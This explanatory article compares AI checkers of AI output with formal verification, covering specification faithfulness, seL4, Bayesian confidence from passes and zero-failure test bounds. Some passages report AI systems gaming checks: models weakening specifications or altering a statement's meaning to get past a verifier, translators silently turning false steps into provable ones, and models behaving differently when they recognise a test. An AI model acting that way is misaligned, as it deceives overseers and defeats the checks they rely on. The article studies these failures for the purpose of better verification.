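# Checking AI outputs with other AI systems, compared with formal verification

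## What a specification is, and the two ways to check an AI's work

AI systems write programs, prove theorems, answer questions and carry out tasks on computers, and somebody has to decide how far to trust the results. People check some of this work, but models now produce code faster than people can review it (Lahiri, 2026, *Intent Formalization*), so machines do much of the checking. One way to check by machine is to use an AI checker, a trained model that judges another AI's output or behaviour. The checker may pass or fail an answer, list the faults in a piece of work, or monitor an AI while it acts. The other way is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that something meets its specification in every case the specification covers.

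A specification is a precise statement of what a program, proof or system must guarantee, in a form a machine can check. The intent is what a person or institution wants before anyone has written it down precisely. A specification is faithful if its meaning matches the intent. Writing a faithful specification is harder than it sounds, even for a task taught in first-year programming courses.

### Sorting a list

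Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, use this request to show how a specification can miss the point. A first attempt might require only that the output be in increasing order. With *f* for the program and *L* for its input, that comes to:

*for every list L, f(L) is in order*

where a list is in order if no item is larger than the one after it. Now take a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. An empty list has no items, so none of them are out of order, and the program meets the specification on every possible input. A verifier will accept it, and the proof will contain no mistake. The specification simply never required the output to hold the same items as the input.

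The textbook chapter *Sort* includes the missing clause. It defines a sorting program as one that meets two conditions:

*for every list L, f(L) is in order, and f(L) is a permutation of L*

A permutation of a list has the same items, each the same number of times, but possibly in a different order. The empty-list program now fails on any non-empty input, such as [3, 1, 2], because its output is missing the items. A program that turns [2, 3, 2] into [2, 3] also fails, because it drops one of the 2s. For plain numbers, the two clauses allow exactly one output for each input, since a given collection of numbers has only one sorted order. But the clauses don't cover everything a user might care about, such as running time, so a program that takes a century to sort a long list still counts as correct.

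Experts make the same mistake outside the classroom. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program to find the elements that two lists share. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet an empty result always satisfies it. The fix was to also require every item that appears in both lists to appear in the result. Verification does not detect such gaps. In the test set that Amster and colleagues used for the programming language Dafny, all 182 programs whose specifications do not match the request still pass verification.

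A program's specification usually has two parts: a precondition, which must hold before the program starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. Filliâtre's *Insertion sort (lists)*, a verified example, uses a helper that inserts one item into a list. The helper's precondition is that the list is already in order. Its postconditions are that the result is in order and contains the old items plus the new one. The guide to Dafny explains that whoever uses such a helper must make sure the precondition holds, and the helper must then make the postconditions hold. The specification guarantees nothing about the result if the original list is out of order.

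These conditions are enough to prove the whole sorting program correct. Insertion sort returns an empty list unchanged, which is correct. It handles any longer list by setting the first item aside, sorting the rest, and inserting the first item into the result. If the program correctly sorts every list of *n* items, then given a list of *n* + 1 items, it sorts the last *n* correctly, so the helper's precondition holds. The helper's postconditions then guarantee an ordered list with all *n* + 1 items. The program is therefore correct for lists of one item, then two, and so on for every length. Testing could not establish this, because it can only try finitely many lists.

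### How software checks a proof

A computer can check such an argument with two kinds of tool. One is an automatic solver, which tries to determine without human help whether a logical statement always holds. Dafny lets programmers write preconditions and postconditions next to their code, turns them into logical statements, and passes these to a solver called Z3. In a small example from the Dafny guide, a program takes two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, and returns *x* + *y* as "more" and *x* − *y* as "less". Its postcondition is that "less" is smaller than *x* and "more" is larger. Dafny rejects the program because *y* might be zero or negative. The same code passes if a precondition requires *y* to be above zero.

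A rejection from a solver is harder to interpret than a pass, because either the program breaks its specification or a proof exists and the solver failed to find it. Solvers can also be fragile. According to a presentation by the Lean project (2026), Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, but when people tried to verify whole programs with it, minor edits to the code could break the proofs.

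The other tool is a proof assistant, such as Lean, in which people or AI systems write definitions and proofs that a computer checks step by step. This usually takes more work, but it can prove statements that no solver could settle alone. Proof assistants contain a lot of code for finding proofs, and most of it can have bugs without doing harm, because only one small part, the kernel, accepts or rejects proofs. According to Lean's manual, every search procedure or shortcut has to produce a full proof, and the kernel only checks it. Nobody therefore has to trust a proof's author, which is useful when the author is an AI. The checking software can still have bugs, such as the since-patched one behind Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

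The kernel checks whether a statement has a valid proof. According to the Lean manual, what the statement means is a separate question for human readers to answer.

### The standard behind an AI checker's verdict

An AI checker needs no formal specification. Someone gives it a piece of work and some instructions, perhaps just "does this program sort a list?", and it returns a verdict. This is an advantage with the empty-list program, which a capable model would very likely reject because it has learned from its training what people mean by sorting, including the requirements they don't state.

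The verdict still depends on a standard, however, which comes partly from the instructions and partly from what the model learned in training. Nobody has written this standard out in full or verified that it matches the intent. It also changes with the instructions. Amster and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 pairs consisting of an English request and a formal specification, and asked whether the two matched. They scored it by averaging the share of matching pairs it accepted and the share of mismatched pairs it rejected. With only that question, the model scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, depending on the formal language. When they added a list of harmless rewordings to ignore and kinds of mismatch to look for, the scores rose to between 83.0% and 88.9%.

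The model and the pairs were the same both times, so the added text alone changed the verdicts. In an earlier version of their tool, Amster and colleagues told the judge to be strict and to flag a mismatch when in doubt. They replaced this with a plain question about whether the two texts express the same guarantee. Each wording sets a different standard, and a user who sees only "pass" or "fail" can't tell which standard the judge applied, or how close it is to the one they had in mind. The researchers could compare the wordings only because they already had the right answers.

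A formal specification can be just as far from the user's intent as an AI checker's standard. But the specification is a fixed text that people can read, dispute and correct, and it means the same thing on every run. The AI checker's standard may well contain more of what the user wants, but no one can inspect it in that way.

### From intent to the world

The sorting example involves a single gap, between what someone wanted and what they wrote down. For a program in use there are more, and they form a chain:

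*intent → specification → formal model of the program → running program → effects in the world*

The formal model is the mathematical description of the program that the verification tool reasons about. A proof covers the link between the specification and this model. The other links need other evidence.

No proof can show that a specification matches the user's intent, because the intent is not a mathematical object. *Sort* quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." As Lahiri argues, only the user can say whether a specification is right, though tests and tools can help the user notice when it isn't.

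A well-known bug in binary search shows how the link from model to running program can fail. Binary search finds an item in an ordered list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the item, and repeating. To find the middle, the usual code adds the lowest and highest positions and halves the sum. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) recounts that the programmer Jon Bentley published a version of this program with a proof of correctness, and that it contained a bug for two decades. Many computers and languages store such numbers in a format that can't exceed 2³¹ − 1, a little over two billion, so a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. Bloch had put the same mistake into Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The bug can only appear with lists of roughly a billion items or more. As Computer Things' *Three ways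 formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) notes, the proof was informal and assumed whole numbers of any size, while the numbers in the running program had a limit.

A case from April 2026 shows what a machine-checked proof can achieve and where it stops. Ten AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. Programs that only copied their input would also satisfy this theorem, so it doesn't establish that the data gets smaller. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes using another AI agent to attack the code. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code in more than 105 million runs on varied and malformed inputs, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One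 was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file whose listed size is in exabytes makes the program crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program depends on and that the proofs assume is correct.

The last link, from running program to effects in the world, depends on hardware, input data and what people do with the output. For example, if the input lists the wrong patients, the output will be wrong even if the program sorts it perfectly. An AI checker can examine any link in the chain, including this one, because it can read a request, a specification or a log of what happened, but it can't guarantee that any of the links holds.

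### What full verification covers: seL4

The best-known formally verified software in real use is seL4. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. (This is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the microkernel's 8,700 lines of C are functionally correct, which means that the code always behaves as its specification describes.

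They worked with three layers. The top layer is an abstract specification of what each operation does, the middle layer is an executable specification of how, and the bottom layer is the C code. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they proved that every step the lower one can take corresponds to a step the upper one permits, so the C code never does anything the abstract specification forbids. For example, the abstract layer permits the scheduler, which decides what runs next, to either idle or pick any task that is ready to run, so someone who reads only that layer can't tell which task goes first. The middle layer narrows this to taking turns in order of priority, and the C code does the same with efficient data structures.

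The proof gives a far stronger guarantee than any amount of testing could. Subject to the proof's assumptions, seL4 can't crash, enter an infinite loop or follow an invalid pointer. The proof assumes nothing about what other programs on the machine do, so it holds even if they are malicious. Student projects and work on a second version had found 16 defects in the C code before verification of that code began in earnest, and verification found another 144. But designing and writing seL4 took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Of those, 11 were specific to seL4, and much of the rest went into reusable tools.

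Klein and colleagues concede that such a proof only shows that the code has exactly the same bugs as its specification. But they argue that the specification is a third the size of the code and easier to think about, and that whole classes of error are gone. They also list the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware as parts they assumed correct without proof in 2009.

Later work has extended the proof in both directions along the chain. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that on the processors it covers, the proof now reaches the machine code that runs. At the other end, researchers have proved that the specification enforces security properties, such as preventing one program from reading another's data without permission. Heiser says this brings the specification closer to what users expect but does not close the gap, because expectations are informal. The proofs apply only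 to a single processor core and exclude information that leaks through timing. The guarantees lapse if the hardware is faulty or an attacker can make it misbehave. According to the seL4 project's account of the proofs, some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and people have to test those by other means.

### One output, or a whole system

A proof can show that one output of a program is correct without showing that the program is always correct. The seL4 proof reached machine code this way. The compiler that translated seL4 from C into machine code has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably has bugs, and nobody proved it correct. Instead, as Heiser explains, a separate set of tools proves that the machine code it produced for seL4 matches the C. That proof covers only this output, so the compiler could still translate the next program incorrectly.

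An AI that writes programs is like the compiler in this respect. A proof that its sorting program is correct holds for every list the program could be given, even if the AI is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the AI's next program will be correct. Likewise, an AI checker's approval of one answer applies only to that answer.

Many of the things people most want to know about an AI are about how the system will behave on inputs nobody has seen yet, such as whether it will refuse to help with a weapon however someone phrases the request, or behave the same way when it has access to real money. An AI checker can review thousands of past responses, but they are evidence about future ones only to the extent that the future resembles the past. To prove such a claim, someone would need a specification of acceptable behaviour and a formal model of the AI and of whatever it acts on. seL4 shows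 that people can prove how a system will behave on every future input when the system is small and they can specify its behaviour in full detail. Even then, according to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work.

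## How much confidence a pass should add

A pass should raise confidence whenever the checker passes good work more often than bad work. This holds even without a specification or a proof, so an unverified AI checker working from a one-line instruction can still provide evidence. How much confidence a pass should add depends on how often the checker passes bad work or fails good work, and on how likely the work was to be good before the check.

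### The value of one pass

Let *p* be the prior, the share of good work before any check. The false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of good outputs that the checker rejects, and the miss rate, *m*, is the share of bad outputs that it passes. Of all outputs, a share *p*(1 − *f*) are good and pass, while (1 − *p*)*m* are bad and pass. The chance that a passed output is good is therefore:

*P(good given pass) = p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m)*

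Suppose an AI writes 1,000 formal specifications, of which 605 are faithful (*p* = 0.605), and an AI checker compares each one with the original request. Amster and colleagues measured *f* = 0.083 and *m* = 0.055 for their tool on Dafny specifications. At those rates, the checker passes about 555 of the 605 faithful specifications and about 22 of the 395 unfaithful ones. About 96% of the specifications that pass are faithful, up from 60.5% before the check, while only about 12% of the rejected ones are faithful.

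These figures only illustrate the calculation, because the prior and the error rates come from different studies. In the test behind the error rates, about half of the specifications matched their requests, and the mismatches were made by deliberately editing correct pairs. An AI's own mistakes may be harder to spot than these edits.

In *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), all the numbers come from one setting. AI agents wrote specifications for programming-contest problems, and the researchers ran each specification on test cases that included inputs contestants had designed to break wrong solutions. An AI judge passed 310 of the 336 specifications that met these tests and 49 of the 191 that did not. It rejected good work about as often as the checker in the first example, but it missed 26% of the bad work instead of 5.5%, so about one in seven of its passes was wrong,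 compared with one in 26.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance that the work is good divided by the chance that it is bad. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives it from Bayes' rule:

*odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − f) / m*

In the first example, the odds start at 605 to 395, or about 1.5. A pass multiplies them by 0.917/0.055, or about 16.7, which gives odds of 25.5 and a probability of 96%. If the multiplier is 1, as with a checker that passes everything, a pass changes nothing. If it is below 1, a pass should lower confidence.

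For someone relying on a pass, missed errors matter more than false rejections. Removing every false rejection in the example would only raise the multiplier from 16.7 to 18.2, while halving the miss rate would double it. A strict checker that rejects half of all good work but misses only 1% of bad work has a multiplier of 50. Its passes are strong evidence that work is good, but its user has to throw away or redo much good work.

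### Why the prior matters

The same checker's verdicts mean different things when the work it checks gets better or worse. With *f* and *m* as in the first example, the results are:

| Good work before the check | Chance a passed output is good | Chance a rejected output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 60.5% | 96% | 88% |
| 90% | 99.3% | 56% |
| 99% | 99.94% | 10% |

When nearly all the work is good, most rejections are mistakes by the checker. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Beyond Compilation*, which studied AI translations of university-level mathematics into Lean. They first used two AI judges to grade translations by an agent built on GPT-5.2, and human reviewers agreed with 54 of the 67 rejections. They later used one of those judges, GPT-5.2, to grade translations by two newer and stronger models. A separate AI review classed only 4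 of the judge's 54 rejections as translation errors. Anyone who assumed from the first result that most rejections are real errors would have badly misjudged the newer models.

### What a second pass adds

If a second checker has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, its pass multiplies the odds by 16.7 again. In the example, this raises the odds from 25.5 to about 426 and confidence from 96% to 99.8%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes a system that uses this kind of calculation to combine the verdicts of several AI verifiers and pick the best answer.

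Independence here means that the second checker is as likely to miss bad work that the first missed as bad work that the first caught, and likewise for rejecting good work. If the two checkers always make the same errors, the second returns the same verdict as the first, and confidence stays at 96%. Many cases fall in between, and the confidence gained from a second pass depends on the second checker's miss rate on bad work that the first has already passed. If that rate is 50%, and the second checker still rejects 8.3% of good work, a second pass raises confidence to only about 98%.

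AI models often share mistakes. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model wrote 30 specifications for the same request. One wrong version appeared eight times and the correct one appeared five times, so choosing the most common version would have selected the wrong one.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how shared errors reduce the value of further passes. In one example, half of the answers are good, and each check passes every good answer and an average of 30% of bad ones. An answer that passes five checks is 99.8% likely to be good if the checks are independent, but 95.3% likely if their verdicts on bad answers have a correlation of 0.3. After ten passes, the figures are 99.9994% and 98.2%, so someone who assumed independence would underestimate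 the chance that the answer is bad about 3,000-fold.

Some bad answers are easier to catch than others. Early checks remove the easy ones, so the bad answers that remain are the ones most likely to pass later checks. If some bad answers can pass every available checker, repeated passes can only raise confidence so far. With a prior of 60.5% that an answer is good, and 1% of bad answers undetectable, no number of passes can raise confidence above about 99.4%, even if the checkers never reject good answers.

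Extra checks can do harm. In another of Han's examples, each check passes an average of 67% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so the first check helps. But fewer good answers than bad ones nearly always pass, so after enough checks most of the surviving answers are bad. Another check helps only if it passes a larger share of the surviving good answers than of the surviving bad ones.

### What a proof adds

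A proof raises confidence in a different claim. A program does what the user wanted if it meets its specification and the specification is faithful. The chance that both are true is:

*P(meets the specification) × P(the specification is faithful, given that the program meets it)*

Suppose that before any check, someone thinks a program has a 70% chance of meeting its specification and the specification has a 60.5% chance of being faithful, and treats the two as independent. The chance that both hold is about 42%. A valid proof raises the 70% to nearly 100%, leaving a little doubt about bugs in the checking software, so the chance that both hold rises to about 60.5%. Proving the same statement again, even with a better tool, can't raise it much further, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about the specification.

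If the specification passes the AI checker from the first example, that second number, the chance that the specification is faithful, rises from 60.5% to 96%, and so does the product. The same AI check without the proof would give only about 67%, because the program might still not meet its specification. A later section derives a bound for such combinations.

The product is a lower bound, because a program can be right even though its specification is wrong. For example, a correct sorting program also meets an incomplete specification that only requires the output to be in order. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent fix real software bugs and write specifications for the fixes. Where the fix passed the benchmark's tests, about half of the specifications failed an audit. A proof that the code meets one of those failed specifications would be a poor reason to trust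 it. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the share of bugs fixed rose from 85% to 95%, but having the agent write its own brought no improvement.

A successful proof can be weak evidence for or against a specification's faithfulness. It rules out specifications that the program cannot meet, including some that are wrong because they demand too much, but a specification that demands too little is easier to satisfy. If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make verification fail, so a success means the specification is faulty. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, saw this happen when they gave models a request and a program that did not satisfy it. Some of the resulting specifications passed verification because they were too weak to exclude the bug or because they had copied it. In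 the same study, an AI method that reasoned about each program in ordinary language predicted whether it met the request better than verification against AI-written specifications did.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 specifications that AI models had written, along with proofs, for Rust programs. Of those that the verifier accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks of the specification without a warning. A warning does not always mean a real fault, but some specifications were clearly wrong. One program was supposed to return the shortest list from a collection. Its specification required the right length but not that the list come from the collection, so for [1, 2] and [3] it allowed the answer [9]. Accepted specifications were better on average than rejected ones, but the models and methods with the highest acceptance rates did not consistently write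 more correct specifications.

Even a check that uses a formal solver gives only evidence that a specification is faithful to the original rule. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model translate a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. Even if it proves they are, both may contain the same misreading of the rule. This method therefore has a miss rate, as an AI judge does, and the same formula gives how much confidence a pass should add.

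### Many uses without a failure

A confidence of 96% has different consequences for separate outputs and for a program that people run many times. If an AI checker reviews each output and 96% of the outputs it passes are good, then about 400 of every 10,000 passed outputs will be bad. If someone has proved a program correct and is 96% sure of its specification, the same 4% doubt applies to all the runs together. Most likely all the runs will be fine, but if the specification is wrong, the program may fail on rare inputs or on every input.

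For a system with no such proof, people usually estimate the failure rate from trials. Suppose the true rate is *q* and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is about −*q*. Showing that a system fails less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, or 299 by the exact calculation in Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

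The bound of 3/*n* means that a system with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/*n*, since that would also depend on the prior. The true rate could still be high enough to matter in use. If it were exactly at the bound, the next *n* uses would have a 95% chance of including a failure. After 3,000 clean trials, a company that expects a million uses can't rule out close to 1,000 failures.

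If failures occur, the same reasoning gives a larger bound. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates AI control policies, sets the bound at the failure rate where the chance of seeing no more failures than were observed falls to a chosen level, which is 5% for a 95% bound. One failure in 300 trials then gives an upper bound of about 1.6%. Getting the bound back down to 1% would take about 475 trials with only one failure.

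Rare failures take many trials to rule out. Kaur compares two possible rates of harmful responses, 0.1% and 0.05%, and finds that a test of 520 prompts with no harmful responses multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result divides those odds by about 14. Kaur also calculates that, with a limit of 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds of a rate below about 1 in 70,000 against a rate half as large, so a developer worried about one catastrophic response in a million needs another kind of evidence.

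### When the bound stops applying

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the trials are independent and each is as likely to fail as a real use. Engineers have long used zero-failure tests to certify equipment, but *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that developers may have already tuned a system to pass. The results then partly reflect that tuning. Rewording the same requests can also make trials dependent. If 3,000 prompts consist of 30 requests, each worded 100 ways, and the system treats all wordings of a request alike, they count as only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

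Conditions can also change after the test, as when new users ask for different things or the developer updates the model or connects the system to new tools. The old trials are still evidence about how the earlier system handled the earlier inputs, but the bound doesn't carry over to the new conditions. Even if the program stays the same, the choice of test inputs can hide failures. Agarwal and colleagues found specifications that passed a contest's official tests but failed on inputs that contestants had designed to break solutions. In the study by Ma and colleagues, about a quarter of the bug fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong on some input.

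The most serious problem arises if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, which Kaur notes AI models can do. Suppose someone gives a system an 80% chance of being safe, a 10% chance of failing often whether or not it recognises a test, and a 10% chance of failing often except when it recognises one. A long run of clean trials almost rules out the second possibility. But a safe system and one that behaves well only under test would both produce that run, so their relative odds stay at 8 to 1. Confidence in safety rises to about 89% and stays there, even after a million more trials.

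A proof over all inputs covers those nobody tested, including rare inputs and ones an attacker chooses, and it holds however many times the system is used. It can also cover a system that recognises tests, because any cue that it is being tested is part of its input. If the formal model includes that input, the proof applies whether or not the cue is present.

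## Checking that the specification says what was meant

A proof gives this protection only if its specification matches what the user meant. Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for turning what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. Lahiri argues that the main obstacle is checking whether those specifications are right, since only the user knows the intent.

Even a short request can be ambiguous. If someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list, [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could become [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each item, or [1, 3, 4], with every repeated item gone. Each reading can be specified precisely, and a program can be proved to meet either specification. Comparing a specification with the wording of the request doesn't show which reading the user meant.

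Lahiri treats this as a research problem for the coming decade. Most results so far concern small, self-contained functions, while most programming work changes existing software, where the intent includes everything that should stay the same. Lahiri also argues that not every program needs a full specification. Sometimes a few tests on the ambiguous points are enough. At the other extreme, a specification can be complete enough for a compiler to generate the code from it, as researchers have done for 20 network data formats.

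### How often AI translations go wrong

Zhang and colleagues asked an agent built on GPT-5.2 to translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but only 57.7% of the 227 also passed a check by two AI judges that the meaning was unchanged. (The first version of the study, which used 400 statements, reported 89.5% and 60.5%.) The judges wrongly rejected 13 faithful translations. They also passed a few unfaithful ones, since an expert who checked a sample of 70 that had passed confirmed only 67. These figures suggest that about 61% of the 227 translations were faithful.

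Letting the agent see Lean's error messages produced a larger number of faithful translations but also many more unfaithful ones. With no tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With error messages it wrote 203, and the judges accepted 127, so the number rejected rose from 9 to 76. An agent can often get rid of an error by changing what the statement means. When agents had error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations that took one or two steps but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably take more steps too, but a high step count is still a reason to check the translation closely.

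Newer models do much better. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, the judge, accepted 83.3% for each model. The true share of faithful translations may be higher, since most of those rejections were mistakes. Both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

### Reading by an expert

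The most direct check is for someone who knows both the subject and the formal language to read the specification. Such a reader can notice any kind of error, and if they also made the request, they can say what it meant. Amster and colleagues report that the team behind one benchmark for verified code read its specifications by hand and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth badly translated.

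Experts also miss errors, as they did with the "strong" specification that an empty list satisfies. Lahiri reports that automated tests in the same evaluation found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two with inconsistencies from copying and pasting.

A reader who doesn't know the conventions of the formal library can't see some errors. One textbook statement in the study by Zhang and colleagues is that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. The Lean version is false, although it looks like a word-for-word match, because Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity. Three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out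 of 10.

Any two reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time on the 69 rejected translations that people had labelled. Most reviewers passed one translation that omitted the condition *a* ≤ *b*, without which the statement is false.

### Running the specification on known cases

People usually find it easier to judge an example than a formula. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that has an AI write several candidate programs and then asks the user about inputs on which they disagree. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. Answering no makes clear that the result should not repeat items. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with the tool, compared with 40% without it. The study was small and concerned code, but users' answers to such questions can also test a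 specification.

A thorough test needs four kinds of case. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate them with a program that must return the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number isn't there. All the cases below except the second use the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30].

| Test case | Faulty specification it exposes | Effect of the fault on a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself, a valid input | Requires each item to be larger than the last | Guarantees nothing for lists with repeated items |
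| [3, 2, 3], an invalid input | Checks only the length of the list | Requires the program to work on unsorted lists |
| Answer −1 for the number 24, which is correct | Allows only positions in the list | Rules out a correct program |
| Answer 3 for the number 20, which is wrong | Allows any position that holds a 20 | Lets a wrong program pass |

For someone relying on a proof, the dangerous faults are a precondition that excludes valid inputs and a postcondition that allows wrong outputs. A proof can succeed despite either one, while the other two faults usually make it fail. (Researchers describe these faults with the words "sound" and "complete", but not consistently. For Agarwal and colleagues, a sound specification accepts nothing that the request forbids. For Lahiri, it rejects nothing that the request allows.)

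Specifications in Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust, are logical formulas that computers can't normally run. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus to turn them into runnable code, then tested AI-written specifications for 581 contest problems, using an average of more than 200 test cases per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six models tested in spring 2026, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex did so for 57.8%, but would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs. In 187 cases where its specification was wrong, it still wrote a correct program 153 times.

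The AI judge that passed 49 of the 191 faulty specifications in this study was GPT-5.3 Codex, assessing its own work.

Programming contests provide a ready supply of wrong outputs, but most projects have no such collection. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, generate wrong outputs automatically. Their system, LeetProof, has an AI write a specification in Lean along with about ten test cases, each with an input and the right output. After an AI judge has reviewed the draft, the system checks three things for each case:

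- the input meets the precondition
- the right output meets the postcondition
- no other output meets the postcondition.

The last check uses random outputs and altered copies of the right one, made, for example, by changing "true" to "false", adding a small amount to a number or deleting an item from a list.

In one example, the program should return "true" exactly when a list is a rotated sorted list, such as [3, 4, 1, 2]. A draft postcondition required only that *if* the result is "true", the list has this property, when it needed "if and only if". The random test found that "false" also met the postcondition for [1, 2, 3], where the right answer is "true". A program that always returns "false" would therefore have passed verification.

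Random testing caught two of seven faulty specifications that had passed LeetProof's AI judge. Two of the other five were too strict; one, for example, required a particular way to break ties. The remaining three contained restrictions that weren't in the request, and all the test cases happened to satisfy them. The same AI writes the specification and the tests, so it can misread the request the same way in both. The search for other acceptable outputs also assumes that each input has only one right answer, so it would wrongly flag a faithful specification for a task with several, such as finding any route through a maze.

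### Testing for vacuity

A specification is vacuous if it holds for reasons unrelated to what the program does. Suppose *P(x)* is the precondition on an input *x*, and *Q(x, y)* is the postcondition on the input and an output *y*. A proof that the program *f* is correct then establishes:

*for every x, if P(x) then Q(x, f(x))*

If no input satisfies *P*, every program meets the specification, because a program can only fail on an input that satisfies *P*. Finding one input that satisfies *P* rules this out, and any valid input from a test set will do. A specification is also empty if every output satisfies *Q*. Ruling that out requires finding an input that satisfies *P* and an output for which *Q* is false.

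Passing both tests shows only that the specification requires something for at least one input. The incomplete sorting specification passes them because a list can be out of order, but it still allows the empty-list program. A harder test is to look for a trivial program that meets the specification. Amster and colleagues note that AlphaVerus, a system that trains AI models to write verified code, includes this test because a model rewarded for verified code otherwise learns to weaken the specification.

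Vacuity also affects autoformalization, in which an AI translates ordinary language into a formal language. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give the example of a false step in a calculation:

*3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51*

If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. An AI translator called Kimina wrote the step with the wrong answer in Lean, making *x* a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and anything follows from it, including the wrong answer. Lean would accept a proof of the false step. When the step had the correct answer, Kimina made *x* a real number, which can satisfy 3ˣ = 5.

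Cornish and colleagues call it silent correction when a translator turns a false step into a true statement, for example through an impossible assumption. To measure it, they took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that experts had found free of errors, and had an AI change each one slightly to make it false. Eight translators put both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute the results. If the prover proves the translation of a false step, the translation must be unfaithful, so this check needs no reference translation. The method relies on the altered steps being false, which three AI judges confirmed for an average of 97.8% of them.

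All four translators trained specifically for the task had high rates of silent correction. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, had the highest rate on the three harder sets of problems. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, had much lower rates. Cornish and colleagues suggest that specialised training teaches models to produce statements that Lean can prove. This may do little harm when the goal is to prove theorems, but it defeats the purpose when someone wants to find mistakes in a chain of reasoning, because the translator repairs them before the proof assistant checks the steps.

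A translator can have a low rate of silent correction and still be unfaithful. One that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid step into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score while discarding the content of every step.

### Proving equivalence to a reference

Someone who has a trusted specification can try to prove that a new one is equivalent to it. This requires showing that the two preconditions accept the same inputs and that, for those inputs, the two postconditions accept the same outputs. The proof covers every case, which no set of tests can do. But few projects have a trusted specification, so researchers mostly use this method to measure how well AI systems write specifications.

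Feng and colleagues evaluated LeetProof in this way on 188 problems from VERINA, a benchmark with specifications that people had written and checked. An AI prover showed that 150 of LeetProof's specifications were equivalent to the references, and the researchers examined the other 38 by hand. They attributed 16 of the mismatches to faults in the references, 14 to harmless differences in preconditions, and 3 to ambiguous requests. They counted the remaining 5 as errors and reported that 97.4% of the specifications matched the intent.

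This is far above the rates for textbook mathematics and contest problems, but the tasks differ. Many VERINA problems are simple, and models may have seen them in training. The system's own developers also classified the 38 differences.

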